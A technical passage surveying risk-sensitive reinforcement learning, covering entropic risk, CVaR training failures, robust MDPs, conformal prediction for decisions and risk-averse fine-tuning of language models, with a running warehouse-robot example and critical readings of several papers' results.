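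This is the recursion for v from the planning problem, with one observed next state s′ in place of the average over all possible next states. Learning Z instead of the score avoids the bias from the logarithm, because each observed step gives an unbiased estimate of the average in the recursion.

In a large problem, a neural network has to estimate Z, and the exponentials make it hard to train. Granados and Pacheco demonstrated this on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The values of Z and the updates to the network shrank almost to zero with cautious settings, and were orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary Q-learning network with risk-seeking settings. The network learned the best policy with only one of the four settings tested.

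They fix this by having the network output the logarithm of Z. The update still contains the factor eˣ(eˣ - eʸ), where x is the network's estimate and y is its target. They rewrite this as e^(x + max(x, y)) times a number between -1 and 1. Only the exponential can now become extreme, and they control it by rescaling each batch of data and clipping the largest updates. With these changes, training found the best policy in all four settings.

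CartPole tests stability but not caution, because the cart and pole respond the same way every time. Clipping might also reduce how much the policy learns from a rare disaster, since disasters produce the largest updates. Granados and Pacheco built the remedy into an actor-critic method, in which a critic network estimates scores and an actor network adjusts its actions to raise them. They report that it reliably learned cautious policies with high returns in simulated robot tasks with added hazards.

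### How CVaR training can miss success

The usual CVaR policy gradient runs the policy N times, keeps the αN runs with the lowest returns and discards the rest. It weights each remaining run by (return - q)/(αN), where q is the estimated VaR. With α = 5% and 400 runs, the algorithm learns from 20.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) showed that training only on the worst runs can stop learning altogether. In the paper's Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path goes through a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has the best average return, but a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR. Early in training, the worst 5% of runs are those that met the guard or never reached the target. The algorithm trains only on these, so it discards any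 run that happens to reach the target by the long path. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

Training stops completely when too many runs share the same worst return. In the maze, as many as 90% of the runs reached neither the guard nor the target, so they all scored the same. Then q equals that common return, every run kept has a weight of zero, and the policy doesn't change. If a fraction b of runs share the worst return and b is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

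n × exp(-2N(b - α)²)

For b = 25%, α = 5%, 400 runs per update and a million updates, this is less than one in ten million.

Greenberg and colleagues made two changes. They started training with α = 100%, which is ordinary risk-neutral learning, and lowered α gradually so that the agent found the target before concentrating on bad runs. They also generated dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and reduced the weight of those runs to compensate. For the robot, a simulator could raise the collision rate from 1% to 20% and give each run with a collision a twentieth of its usual weight. In theory, sampling only from the tail reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which makes up for the discarded runs. On the maze, driving and server-allocation tasks, their method learned faster than the standard CVaR gradient and reached a better CVaR and a better average.

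Adding danger requires a simulator, or at least some control over the conditions. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) reviews later methods that don't need it. One from 2024 mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, and works mainly when caution changes the best action in only a few states. Another from the same year predicts at each step how likely the run is to end in the tail, and weights the reward by that probability.

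A 2025 method, return capping, stops counting reward above the best policy's VaR. For the robot's choice between yard and corridor, that VaR is 80. A clean yard crossing then counts as 80, and the yard averages 0.99 × 80 - 10 = 69.2, compared with 80 for the corridor. With the cap, ordinary risk-neutral learning can find the cautious policy using every run. Nobody knows the right cap before finding the best policy, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

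Since CVaR is an average of VaRs, Luo and Delage calculate part of its gradient from VaRs without changing the objective. VaR has a correct step-by-step recursion, so an algorithm can learn it from every step of every run, including the successful ones. In tasks where they could check that the learned behaviour was cautious, the combined gradient did much better than the plain CVaR gradient and consistently beat the other methods. Their policies depend only on the current state, so they may not reach the best possible CVaR.

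### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning often represents the distribution of returns by a set of quantiles, which are VaRs at different levels. To learn the 5% quantile, the algorithm raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step when a return is above the estimate and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when a return is below. The two movements balance when 5% of returns are below the estimate. When a problem involves several decisions in sequence, the algorithm compares its estimate with the current reward plus a return drawn from the distribution it has learned for the next state.

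Whether a network's estimate includes a rare disaster depends on which quantiles it learns. Suppose a network learns 32 evenly spaced quantiles of Plan A, the lowest at about 1.6%. Wrecks make up only 1% of returns, so all 32 quantiles converge to 100 and the yard looks completely safe, no matter how much data the network has. With 200 quantiles, the lowest two, at 0.25% and 0.75%, converge to -1,000, and the average of all 200 is the correct 89.

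*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) applies this approach to financial hedging. A bank that has sold an option may have to pay a customer if a share price rises, and it can offset this risk by trading the share. Trading costs and gaps between trades generally make a perfect hedge impossible. In deep hedging, a neural network learns from simulated price paths which trades give the best risk-adjusted profit. The standard method fixes the risk preference before training, so a bank that wants to change from 5% CVaR to 2.5% has to retrain the network.

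Cherrat and colleagues learn the quantiles of the final profit once and apply the preference as weights on them. CVaR and its mixtures have fixed weights, and applying the exponential re-weighting to the same quantiles gives the entropic score. To improve a policy, they replace the risk measure with an ordinary expected utility that is never higher than the true score and has the same gradient at the current policy. They solve this simpler problem, build a new utility around the improved policy, and repeat.

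The average squared weight for each preference roughly indicates how many times as much data that preference requires as the mean. It is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR, or 20 at α = 5%. For entropic risk, it depends on the returns. For Plan A, it is about 1.5 at β = 0.002 and 51 at β = 0.005.

In experiments, methods that search directly for a policy came within 2% of the best hedges found by dynamic programming. Dynamic programming needs a known market model, so this comparison shows that the methods can find a good hedge in such a model, but not how well the hedge would work when real prices behave differently. A single set of learned quantiles also supported planning under preferences chosen later.

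### How much data caution needs

Theorists measure the difficulty of learning by the number of samples an algorithm needs to come within ε of the best score with high probability. Mortensen and Talebi derived the first such bounds for nested entropic risk with discounting. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to learn the scores grows as follows:

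| Goal | Bound | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | Upper and lower | SA / [ε²(1 - γ)³] |
| Entropic risk | Lower | SA × e^(β/(1-γ)) / [ε²β²] |
| Entropic risk | Upper, Mortensen and Talebi | SA × e^(2β/(1-γ)) / [ε²β²(1 - γ)²] |
| Entropic risk | Upper, October 2026 | SA × e^(β/(1-γ)) / [ε²β²(1 - γ)²] |

In the worst case, the data required for cautious learning grows exponentially with β/(1 - γ) for every algorithm. This follows from the lower bound, which is the minimum number of samples any algorithm needs in the hardest problems. An upper bound only guarantees that a certain number of samples is enough for a particular algorithm.

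The quantity β/(1 - γ) is β times the largest possible total reward. It appears in the exponent because a loss of size L can dominate an entropic score even when its probability is only about exp(-βL), and a learner needs about exp(βL) samples to detect an event that rare. The robot's returns span 1,100 points, so exp(βL) is about 9 at β = 0.002, 245 at β = 0.005 and 60,000 at β = 0.01. A designer can estimate this number before collecting data and reduce β or the range of returns if it is too large.

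The October 2026 bound, from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026), halves the exponent, so the upper bound now matches the exponential part of the lower one. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls from 20 to 10 and the guarantee improves by a factor of about 22,000. The algorithm is unchanged. It estimates the transition probabilities from samples and plans as if the estimates were correct. The new proof shows that it needs less data than the earlier bound suggested. For learning the scores, the remaining gap is a factor of 1/(1 - γ)², or 400 in this example, and it can be larger for learning a policy.

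A robot owner may have only a log of past trips and no simulator. In November 2026 the same three researchers covered this case in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*. Their algorithm builds a model from the log and subtracts a penalty from the reward of any action with few records, so the planner avoids those actions.

The amount of data needed now also depends on coverage, which compares how often the best policy takes each action with how often that action appears in the log. If the best policy takes an action 50 times as often as it appears in the log, the algorithm may need about 50 times as much data. The log doesn't have to cover bad policies, so if the corridor is best, a log of mostly corridor trips can be enough.

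Both the upper and lower bounds still grow exponentially. As β approaches zero, the lower bound approaches the known requirement for risk-neutral learning from a log. The upper bound has an extra factor that becomes large if the best policy rarely visits some state, and it isn't yet clear whether that factor is necessary.

### Four tests of exponential utility

Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested an actor-critic method for nested entropic risk. The method changes all the policy's parameters slightly in one direction and then in the opposite direction, runs the policy once with each change, and moves towards the version its critic scores higher. The critic is linear, so its estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, usually 20. This makes convergence easier to prove but limits the critic to simple patterns. The researchers imposed the same restriction on the rival methods, so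 the comparisons don't show how those methods would perform with their usual neural networks.

The critic is also biased. It uses a learned model of the next state to avoid taking the logarithm of an average. According to the paper's analysis, once this model is accurate, the critic does ordinary risk-neutral learning on a reward with an extra term for how unpredictable the next state is. When converted back to points, that term rewards unpredictability at cautious settings and penalises it at risk-seeking ones, the opposite of what one would want. This makes it hard to say how much of the behaviour in these tests comes from exponential utility.

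The simplest test was cliff walking, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The cautious agent, with β = 0.01, stayed farthest from the edge and took 17.0 steps on average. The risk-neutral agent took 15.5 and the risk-seeking one 15.0. Two of the three CVaR methods produced shorter routes of 14.2 and 14.5 steps, but did not keep a consistent safety margin.

These are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, and the gap between the cautious and risk-neutral agents is slightly less than two standard errors. The grid is also deterministic, so the only danger comes from the agent's own occasional random actions. An agent that always chose the same safe action at each point could walk along the edge without falling.

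The medical test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The agent controlled insulin but saw only the current blood glucose, not meals. The cautious agent kept glucose stable in a simulated adult. A risk-neutral version of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning method, swung between extremes and eventually drove glucose to a fatal low. The paper shows this in a plot but doesn't report the time spent in a safe range. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so caution may not account for the whole difference. Five successful runs would be weak evidence for a medical device, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level.

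In a simulated power grid, caution lowered total reward but improved results in the worst steps, as expected. The cautious agent's total reward over 200 steps was -182, compared with -170 for the risk-neutral agent. Its average reward over the worst 5% of steps was -3.11, compared with -4.05 for the risk-neutral agent. It overloaded power lines in 54% of steps instead of 61%, which is still far from safe operation.

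The portfolio test used real share prices. The agent divided its money among ten large American companies and a proxy for the rest of the market, and it could borrow and bet on falling prices without limit. It trained on data from 2013–2019. The researchers used 2020 to choose β and tested the result on 2021–2023. In the table, exposure is the total size of all positions relative to the agent's wealth, and drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. Drawdown is calculated without compounding, so it can exceed 100%.

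| Setting | Return, 2021–2023 | Largest drawdown | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, β = 0.10 | +46% | 24.9% | 1.1 |
| Cautious, β = 0.05 | +24% | 13.4% | up to 1.9 |
| Cautious, β = 0.01 (selected) | +22% | 23.1% | 1.4 |
| Risk-neutral | -90% | 129.8% | 8.8 |
| Risk-seeking, β = -0.01 | -85% | 213.1% | 2.4 |
| CVaR rival (selected) | +47% | 19.1% | 2.5 |

The selected cautious setting earned less than half the return of the competing CVaR method and had a deeper drawdown. Jonnalagadda and colleagues say they wanted to show that a simpler method with a single adjustable parameter could give broadly comparable results, not to beat such methods, but "comparable" is a generous description of these results.

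They also argue that β moves the policy smoothly between risk and return. The table doesn't support this well, since the most cautious of the three cautious settings had both the highest return and the deepest drawdown. They selected β using the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its volatility. The paper gives a ratio of -0.86 for the test period, but a portfolio that gained 46% must have had a positive average daily return, so its Sharpe ratio before subtracting interest should be positive.

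All three cautious settings kept borrowing low and made money, while the risk-neutral agent built positions worth 8.8 times its wealth and lost almost everything. But the reward was the logarithm of each day's growth, so even the risk-neutral agent was trying to maximize Kelly's growth rate, which already limits the size of bets when the estimated odds are right. It estimated those odds from 2013–2019 data, and Jonnalagadda and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to overfitting those years. A simple limit on borrowing might have prevented much of the loss. More random seeds wouldn't settle the question, because every run is tested on the same three years of prices, with one long market fall in 2022.

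## Guarding against wrong probabilities

The risk-neutral portfolio agent lost almost everything partly because it estimated its probabilities from 2013–2019 data and then traded in 2021–2023. Any planner that relies on estimated probabilities runs this risk. One response is to plan for a range of probabilities, which a planner that uses exponential utility does without extra calculation.

### An adversary who pays a fee

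Suppose a risk-neutral owner doubts the model's probabilities, P. She imagines an adversary who can replace P with any other distribution Q to make her average return as low as possible. In exchange, the adversary must pay her a fee that grows with the KL divergence between the two distributions:

KL(Q, P) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x)/p(x) ]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of return x under P and Q. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the fee is the divergence divided by β, the adversary's best choice leaves the owner with exactly the entropic score:

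ρ(X) = min over Q of [ E_Q[X] + (1/β) × KL(Q, P) ]

where E_Q means the average under Q. The proof is short:

1. Let Q* be the re-weighted distribution that exponential utility produces. Its probabilities are p(x) exp(-βx)/M, where M = E[exp(-βX)] makes them add up to 1.
2. For any Q, writing out the logarithms gives KL(Q, Q*) = KL(Q, P) + β E_Q[X] + ln M.
3. Dividing by β and rearranging gives E_Q[X] + KL(Q, P)/β = -(1/β) ln M + KL(Q, Q*)/β.
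4. The term -(1/β) ln M is the entropic score. The other term on the right is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimum is the entropic score.

In Plan A, the adversary has only the probability of a wreck to choose. At β = 0.001 the options look like this:

| Probability of a wreck | Average return | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 89.0 | 0 | 89.0 |
| 2% | 78.0 | 3.9 | 81.9 |
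| 2.9% | 67.6 | 12.6 | 80.2 |
| 5% | 45.0 | 41.3 | 86.3 |
| 10% | -10.0 | 144.5 | 134.5 |

The adversary does best by setting the probability of a wreck to 2.9%, the weight that exponential utility gives it. The average of 67.6 and the fee of 12.6 then add up to 80.2, the same score that the utility formula gave. Going above 2.9% raises the fee by more than it lowers the average.

So an owner who trusts the 1% but dislikes large losses ranks every plan in the same order as an owner who cares only about the average but doubts the 1%, and watching their robots would not reveal which owner is which.

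The formula also limits how low the true average can be when the model is wrong. That average is at least the score minus the penalty for the true distribution. If the true collision rate is 2.5%, the penalty is 8.0 points, so the yard must average at least 72.1, and its actual average is 72.5.

### Limits in place of fees

CVaR and EVaR also give the owner's worst-case average, but they limit how far the adversary can change the probabilities instead of imposing a penalty for changing them. At α = 5%, CVaR lets the adversary multiply each probability by at most 20, and EVaR allows a KL divergence of up to 3.0. The adversary in the table chose a divergence of only 0.0126.

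*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) described CVaR as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within an error budget. The paper's method for computing the best policy later proved faulty, but this interpretation doesn't depend on it.

A fee and a limit can lead to different choices even when the adversary picks the same distribution. With a limit of 0.0126 on the divergence, the adversary raises the probability of a wreck to 2.9%, just as it does with the fee. But the yard scores 67.6 with the limit, so the robot takes the corridor, and 80.2 with the fee, so the robot crosses the yard. The limit suits an owner who considers every model inside it a serious possibility, while the fee suits one who finds models less believable the further they are from her own.

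### Changing the probabilities at every step

A robust MDP is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within some set. The planner looks for the policy with the best average outcome under the worst probabilities in that set. Osogami (2012) proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust MDP in which an adversary can change the probabilities at every step, but incurs a penalty each time based on their KL divergence from the original probabilities.

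For example, suppose the robot can't turn round in the yard with the blind crossing. At β = 0.002, the adversary raises the chance of meeting a forklift from 25% to 31%, which adds 4 points to the fee. It also raises the chance of colliding with that forklift from 4% to 27%, which adds 49 points on average. The overall chance of a collision becomes 8.4%, and the average return is 8.1. Adding the total fee of 53.3 gives a score of 61.4, the same as for a yard with a single 1% risk.

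The exponential recursion computes the worst probabilities at every step with about as much work as planning for the average. Osogami's formulas multiply the divergence by the risk parameter where they should divide by it. They also use costs instead of gains.

Osogami proved a similar result for nested CVaR, which explains why nested CVaR is so pessimistic. At every step, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. At α = 5%, it can make the forklift's presence certain and then raise the chance of a collision from 4% to 80%, so the yard averages -780. Under static CVaR, the product of the factors for the two steps can't exceed 20, so the overall chance of a collision rises only to 20%.

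A single α also gives the designer little control, since a small value can lead the adversary to give good outcomes zero probability, and a large one may allow too little change to the probabilities. To fix this, Osogami replaced the single limit with a concave distortion function, like those used to define spectral measures. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, describes later work that extended the equivalence to all spectral measures and to robust MDPs with a penalty term.

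### Doubting the weights and doubting the models

Robust control, a branch of engineering, designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought its methods into economics. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2006), they and their colleagues studied a decision maker who treats a model as an approximation and fears that the data come from another process within a limited KL divergence of the model. They connected several games against an adversary to risk-sensitive control and to max-min expected utility, a theory Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989.

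A max-min agent keeps a set of possible probabilities and ranks each plan by its lowest average across that set. Suppose the yard has two gates, one with a 2% risk of a wreck and the other with none, but nobody knows which is which. Either gate might average only 78, so the agent prefers the corridor at 80. If a fair coin chooses the gate, however, the risk is 1% whichever gate is the dangerous one, and the average is 89, so the agent prefers the coin toss to the corridor or to either gate. Once the coin has landed, the chosen gate's lowest average is 78 again and the agent would rather take the corridor. This kind of caution can therefore also make an agent abandon its plan.

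Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate two kinds of doubt. The doubt is about ambiguity if the owner has one model with a 0.5% collision rate and another with 2.5%, and does not know how much weight to give each. The doubt is about misspecification if she suspects that both are wrong, perhaps because the warehouse is about to change its forklifts. Hansen and Sargent argue that some well-known axioms for cautious choice, which other economists had based on robust control, actually describe ambiguity.

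KL divergence can handle both kinds of doubt. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) splits it into one part for an unknown parameter, such as the collision rate, and another for the next observation, so a designer can set a separate penalty for each.

### How much error to fear

Osogami notes that robust policies are often too conservative. At β = 0.005, for example, the adversary sets the chance of a wreck at 71%, which would make the chance of ten safe crossings in a row about four in a million. An owner who has seen one wreck in a hundred crossings has no reason to plan for such a high rate.

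In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent suggest using the data to decide how much error to guard against. They apply the statistical theory of detection, which measures how easily someone could use a given record to tell two models apart. The decision-maker can then leave out models that the record would already have shown to be wrong.

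A simple version for the robot sets β from a confidence limit on the collision rate. After one wreck in 100 crossings, the estimated rate is 1% and the 95% upper limit is about 4.7%. The adversary chooses that upper limit when β is about 0.0014, and at this β the robot takes the corridor. After ten wrecks in 1,000 crossings, the estimate is still 1%, but the upper limit falls to 1.7% and β to about 0.0005, so the robot crosses the yard.

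Reducing β as data accumulates only makes sense if β represents doubt about the model. An owner who couldn't survive a wreck has the same reason for caution after 1,000 crossings as after 100. Because β can reflect both her doubt and the harm a wreck would do her, she has to decide how much of it comes from each before she reduces it.

### Disasters with probability zero

None of these adversaries can add an outcome that the model leaves out. The KL divergence is infinite if Q gives any weight to an event with probability zero under P, so the penalty rules out any such Q. The CVaR limit has the same effect, because multiplying a zero probability by at most 20 leaves it at zero.

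This can lead a cautious robot to choose the wrong route. In the robot's model, the corridor always returns 80 points, so the adversary has nothing to change and the corridor scores 80 at every β, while the yard's score falls as β rises. Suppose the corridor actually floods on 1% of trips and a flood returns -1,200. Its true average is then 67.2, and its true entropic score at β = 0.002 is about 24, compared with 61.4 for the yard. A robot with β = 0.002 would still choose the corridor, and a higher β would strengthen that preference.

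The designer can add a flood to the model with a small probability, which the adversary can raise. But the score then depends heavily on a guess, as it did with the one-in-a-million fire. Some other robust methods measure how far probability has to move from one outcome to another, so the adversary can create new outcomes close to those in the model. But a flood that loses 1,200 points is far from a routine delivery worth 80, so the adversary would still need a large budget to reach it.

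### When nobody knows the collision rate

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 75% chance that the collision rate is 0.5% and a 25% chance that it is 2.5%. The chance of a wreck on the next trip is then exactly 1%, so every score for a single trip is the same as before.

Over 1,000 trips the results are very different, because the same unknown rate applies to all of them. If the owner applies entropic risk with β = 0.001 to the total, the yard is worth about 80,200 points when the rate is known to be 1%, but only about 52,500 when the rate is uncertain. After 100 safe crossings, the chance of the higher rate has dropped from 25% to about 4%, but the score for the next 1,000 trips rises only to about 54,300. With so much at stake, the higher rate dominates the score until its probability is close to zero.

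An alternative is to treat chance and ignorance separately. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* first averages over chance within each model, then applies a risk measure across the models. Several older methods turn out to be special cases:

| Measure across the models | Name of the method | Value of one yard trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Multi-model MDP | 89 |
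| Worst case | Robust MDP | 72.5 |
| Best case | Optimistic MDP | 94.5 |
| 5% VaR | Percentile optimisation | 72.5 |

This kind of caution can fade as the robot learns. With 5% CVaR across the models, a yard trip is worth 72.5 at first and about 76 after 100 safe crossings, so the robot keeps to the corridor. After 200 safe crossings, the trip is worth about 92, and the robot can use the yard. However, this approach is risk-neutral about chance, so it suits an owner who can pay for wrecks. *RASR* (2022) uses entropic risk and EVaR to deal with both chance and uncertainty about the model.

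It also matters whether the unknown rate stays fixed or changes between trips. Suppose the two rates are equally likely and the robot makes no more crossings after a wreck. If the rate is fixed, the robot averages 200 crossings at the lower rate and 40 at the higher, so the average is 120. If the rate is redrawn for each trip, the risk is 1.5% every time and the average is only 67.

A fixed rate makes planning harder because past trips contain information about it, so the best action may depend on those trips. Finding the best policy for a multi-model MDP is NP-hard when the model is fixed, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. When each step draws a new model, dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently.

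The paper's main result is that, under mild conditions, dynamic programming can optimise only the mean, the worst case and the best case across models. It can't optimise exponential utility across models, even though exponential utility is one of the few measures it can optimise when the risk comes from chance. One likely reason is that these MDPs discount later rewards, which also changes the degree of caution in ordinary exponential planning. Designers who want VaR, CVaR or entropic risk across models have to add information to the state, search for a policy by gradient methods, or use a nested measure.

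### Losses that remain after hedging

In finance, "model risk" can refer to something narrower than wrong probabilities. McCloud (2026), in *Model Risk Analysis for Entropic Hedging Strategies*, uses it for the profit or loss that remains after a dealer hedges a derivative, a contract whose value depends on other prices. The dealer chooses the hedge with the best entropic score. McCloud divides the remaining risk into four penalties:

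- Convexity: the derivative's value follows a curve as prices move, while the hedge follows a straight line. Hedging more often reduces this penalty but raises trading costs.
- Dimensionality: the derivative depends on something that no available asset tracks.
- Funding: the price of the derivative doesn't match the cost of its hedge, and the dealer has no risk-free way to finance the difference.
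- Strategy: the dealer has chosen a hedge other than the best one.

The dealer gets the score per unit by subtracting β/2 times the position size times the sum of the penalties. None of the penalties can be negative, and the dealer can eliminate only the one for strategy. The dealer covers the rest with a gap between buying and selling prices. Larger positions need a wider gap. If the derivative's losses grow with the square of a price move, the score falls to minus infinity at a finite position size.

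After each period, the dealer can divide the actual profit or loss into the same four parts to see where it came from. But the formulas are exact only if the underlying prices are normally distributed and the derivative's value is at most quadratic in the same random factors. They also assume the estimated volatilities are correct, so errors in those estimates will make all four penalties wrong.

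### Acting on the worst label in a prediction set

Another approach doesn't require accurate probabilities. A system can produce a prediction set instead of a single answer. This is a list of possible labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 - α. Conformal prediction methods build such sets from any trained model, using past cases with known labels to decide how large the sets must be.

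Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied how to act on these sets. If the set is all the decision maker knows, and α is below 50%, the best rule is to choose the action with the highest utility under the worst label in the set. In their medical example, the utilities are:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
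|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If a patient's set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The system orders more tests because that action has the highest of these, 4. A system that maximised average utility would take no action if it considered "normal" more than 57% likely.

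Kiyani and colleagues proved that reducing a full set of probabilities to a list of possible labels loses nothing useful for one particular goal. The goal is to state a minimum utility for each case so that the minimum holds in at least 1 - α of cases and is as high as possible on average. Any policy that meets this coverage requirement defines a set of labels for each case, containing every label for which the chosen action would achieve at least the stated minimum. The true label is in the set exactly when the minimum holds, so the set has the required coverage. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case utility over that set then gives a minimum at least as high as the original one.

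The Risk-Averse Calibration algorithm starts with a trained model's probabilities and adjusts one number until the sets cover enough of the past cases. A poor model makes the sets larger and the promises weaker, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

In a test on chest X-rays, maximising average utility led to no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 2% reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. It also guaranteed more utility at every α than three other ways of building the sets. An error rate above 60% suggests a weak classifier, so the benefit could be smaller with a better one. The utilities came from an AI-assisted process, and different values could also change the results.

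In a second test, the system recommended films, and the utility of a recommendation was the user's rating minus 3. With α = 5%, the algorithm made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

The goal in these promises is a form of VaR, and Kiyani and colleagues do not cover CVaR. The method therefore does not account for how bad the outcome is when a promise fails. With α = 5%, the robot's prediction set for the yard can leave out the collision, because "no collision" is right 99% of the time, and the robot crosses. With α = 0.5%, the set has to include the collision, and the robot takes the corridor. The owner needs at least 199 recorded crossings before a set at this α can exclude any outcome.

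The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 2% of patients have a rare disease, a system with α = 2% could miss every one of them and still meet its target. Kiyani and colleagues suggest extending the method to give separate guarantees for particular groups, labels or actions.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when a hospital buys a new scanner. It also fails when a robot that collected all its data by day starts crossing the yard at night, and more daytime data would not restore the guarantee.

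## Applying risk measures to language models and AI agents

A language model is a policy, like the robot's rule for choosing a route. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the return is usually a single score for the finished response. A forklift may or may not hit the robot when the robot enters the yard, but adding a given token to a text always produces the same next state. For a given prompt, all the randomness therefore comes from the model's own sampling.

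In principle, this means a policy can be cautious without lowering its average score. The policy with the best average score on a prompt always gives the highest-scoring response, so it also has the best CVaR, entropic score and worst case. In practice, optimizing the average and optimizing the tail lead to different policies because training is imperfect and developers add a penalty that stops the model from settling on one response. The two goals also conflict when the model works as an agent, because websites, users and other software bring back outside randomness.

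### What tuning on a score leaves behind

Developers usually take a model that has learned to predict text and tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward - λ × KL(tuned model, original model)

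The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original, and λ sets how large the penalty is for moving. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

In the exact solution to this problem, the tuned model gives each response its original probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, that response's reward is 10 points below that of the others, and λ is 2. Ideal training multiplies the response's probability by about exp(-5), which reduces it to about one in 15,000. The harmful response then lowers the average reward by less than a thousandth of a point, but the model would still give it about 67,000 times in a billion conversations.

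Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard training algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it during training. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so it gets fewer chances to learn from them.

### Training on the worst responses

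Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, replaced the average reward with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Their algorithm ranks the sampled responses by reward and trains on the lowest-ranked ones. On the prompts where models did worst, it achieved a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF and the other methods tested. They also extended the experiments to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

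Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the objective as the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. This objective is risk-averse about responses but risk-neutral about prompts. Suppose a harmful response scores -10 and any other response scores 1. If a model gives a harmful response to every prompt 5% of the time, its objective value is -10 at α = 5%. If another model always gives harmful responses to 5% of prompts and never to the rest, its objective value is 0.45. Both models give harmful responses equally often, and a CVaR over all responses together would be -10 for both. A developer who worries about a few dangerous topics should therefore check the tail across prompts as well.

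Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each α. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so an operator can change the degree of caution without retraining. Training works like this:

1. Draw a prompt and a value of α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and sample 32 responses.
2. Use a small network to estimate the threshold below which a response belongs to the tail.
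3. Adjust that threshold and the language model together to raise the CVaR, using the formula that subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall from the threshold.

Inside the language model, another small network turns α into weights on five sets of adjustments to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. This adds about 1% to the size of a model with 70 million parameters. Stating α in the prompt instead worked less well, even after training.

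The tests covered harmful answers, positive film reviews and toxic text. The next table compares two versions of Chaudhary and colleagues' method with the adjustable model, all built on the 70-million-parameter model. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Responses averaged | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
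| Avoiding harm | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 20% | -0.105 | -0.292 | -0.105 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 80% | -0.086 | -0.094 | -0.083 |

Film reviews are the only task where caution seems to lower broader performance, with the average score over the worst 80% of reviews falling from 0.89 to 0.79. This drop is doubtful because the standard deviation across training runs was about 0.25 and the less cautious model's figures are inconsistent. If its worst 20% of reviews average 0.29 and its worst 80% average 0.89, the 60% in between must average 1.09, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1.

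On the other two tasks, the more cautious model did better even on the worst 80% of responses. This partly reflects weak training, because a model trained on the worst 90% should have been close to the best on the worst 80%. None of these figures is an average over all responses, so they don't show how much caution lowers that average.

The results were similar with larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the adjustable model scored 8.68 on the worst 20% of responses in the harm test. The original scored -2.70, or 1.10 when prompted to be cautious.

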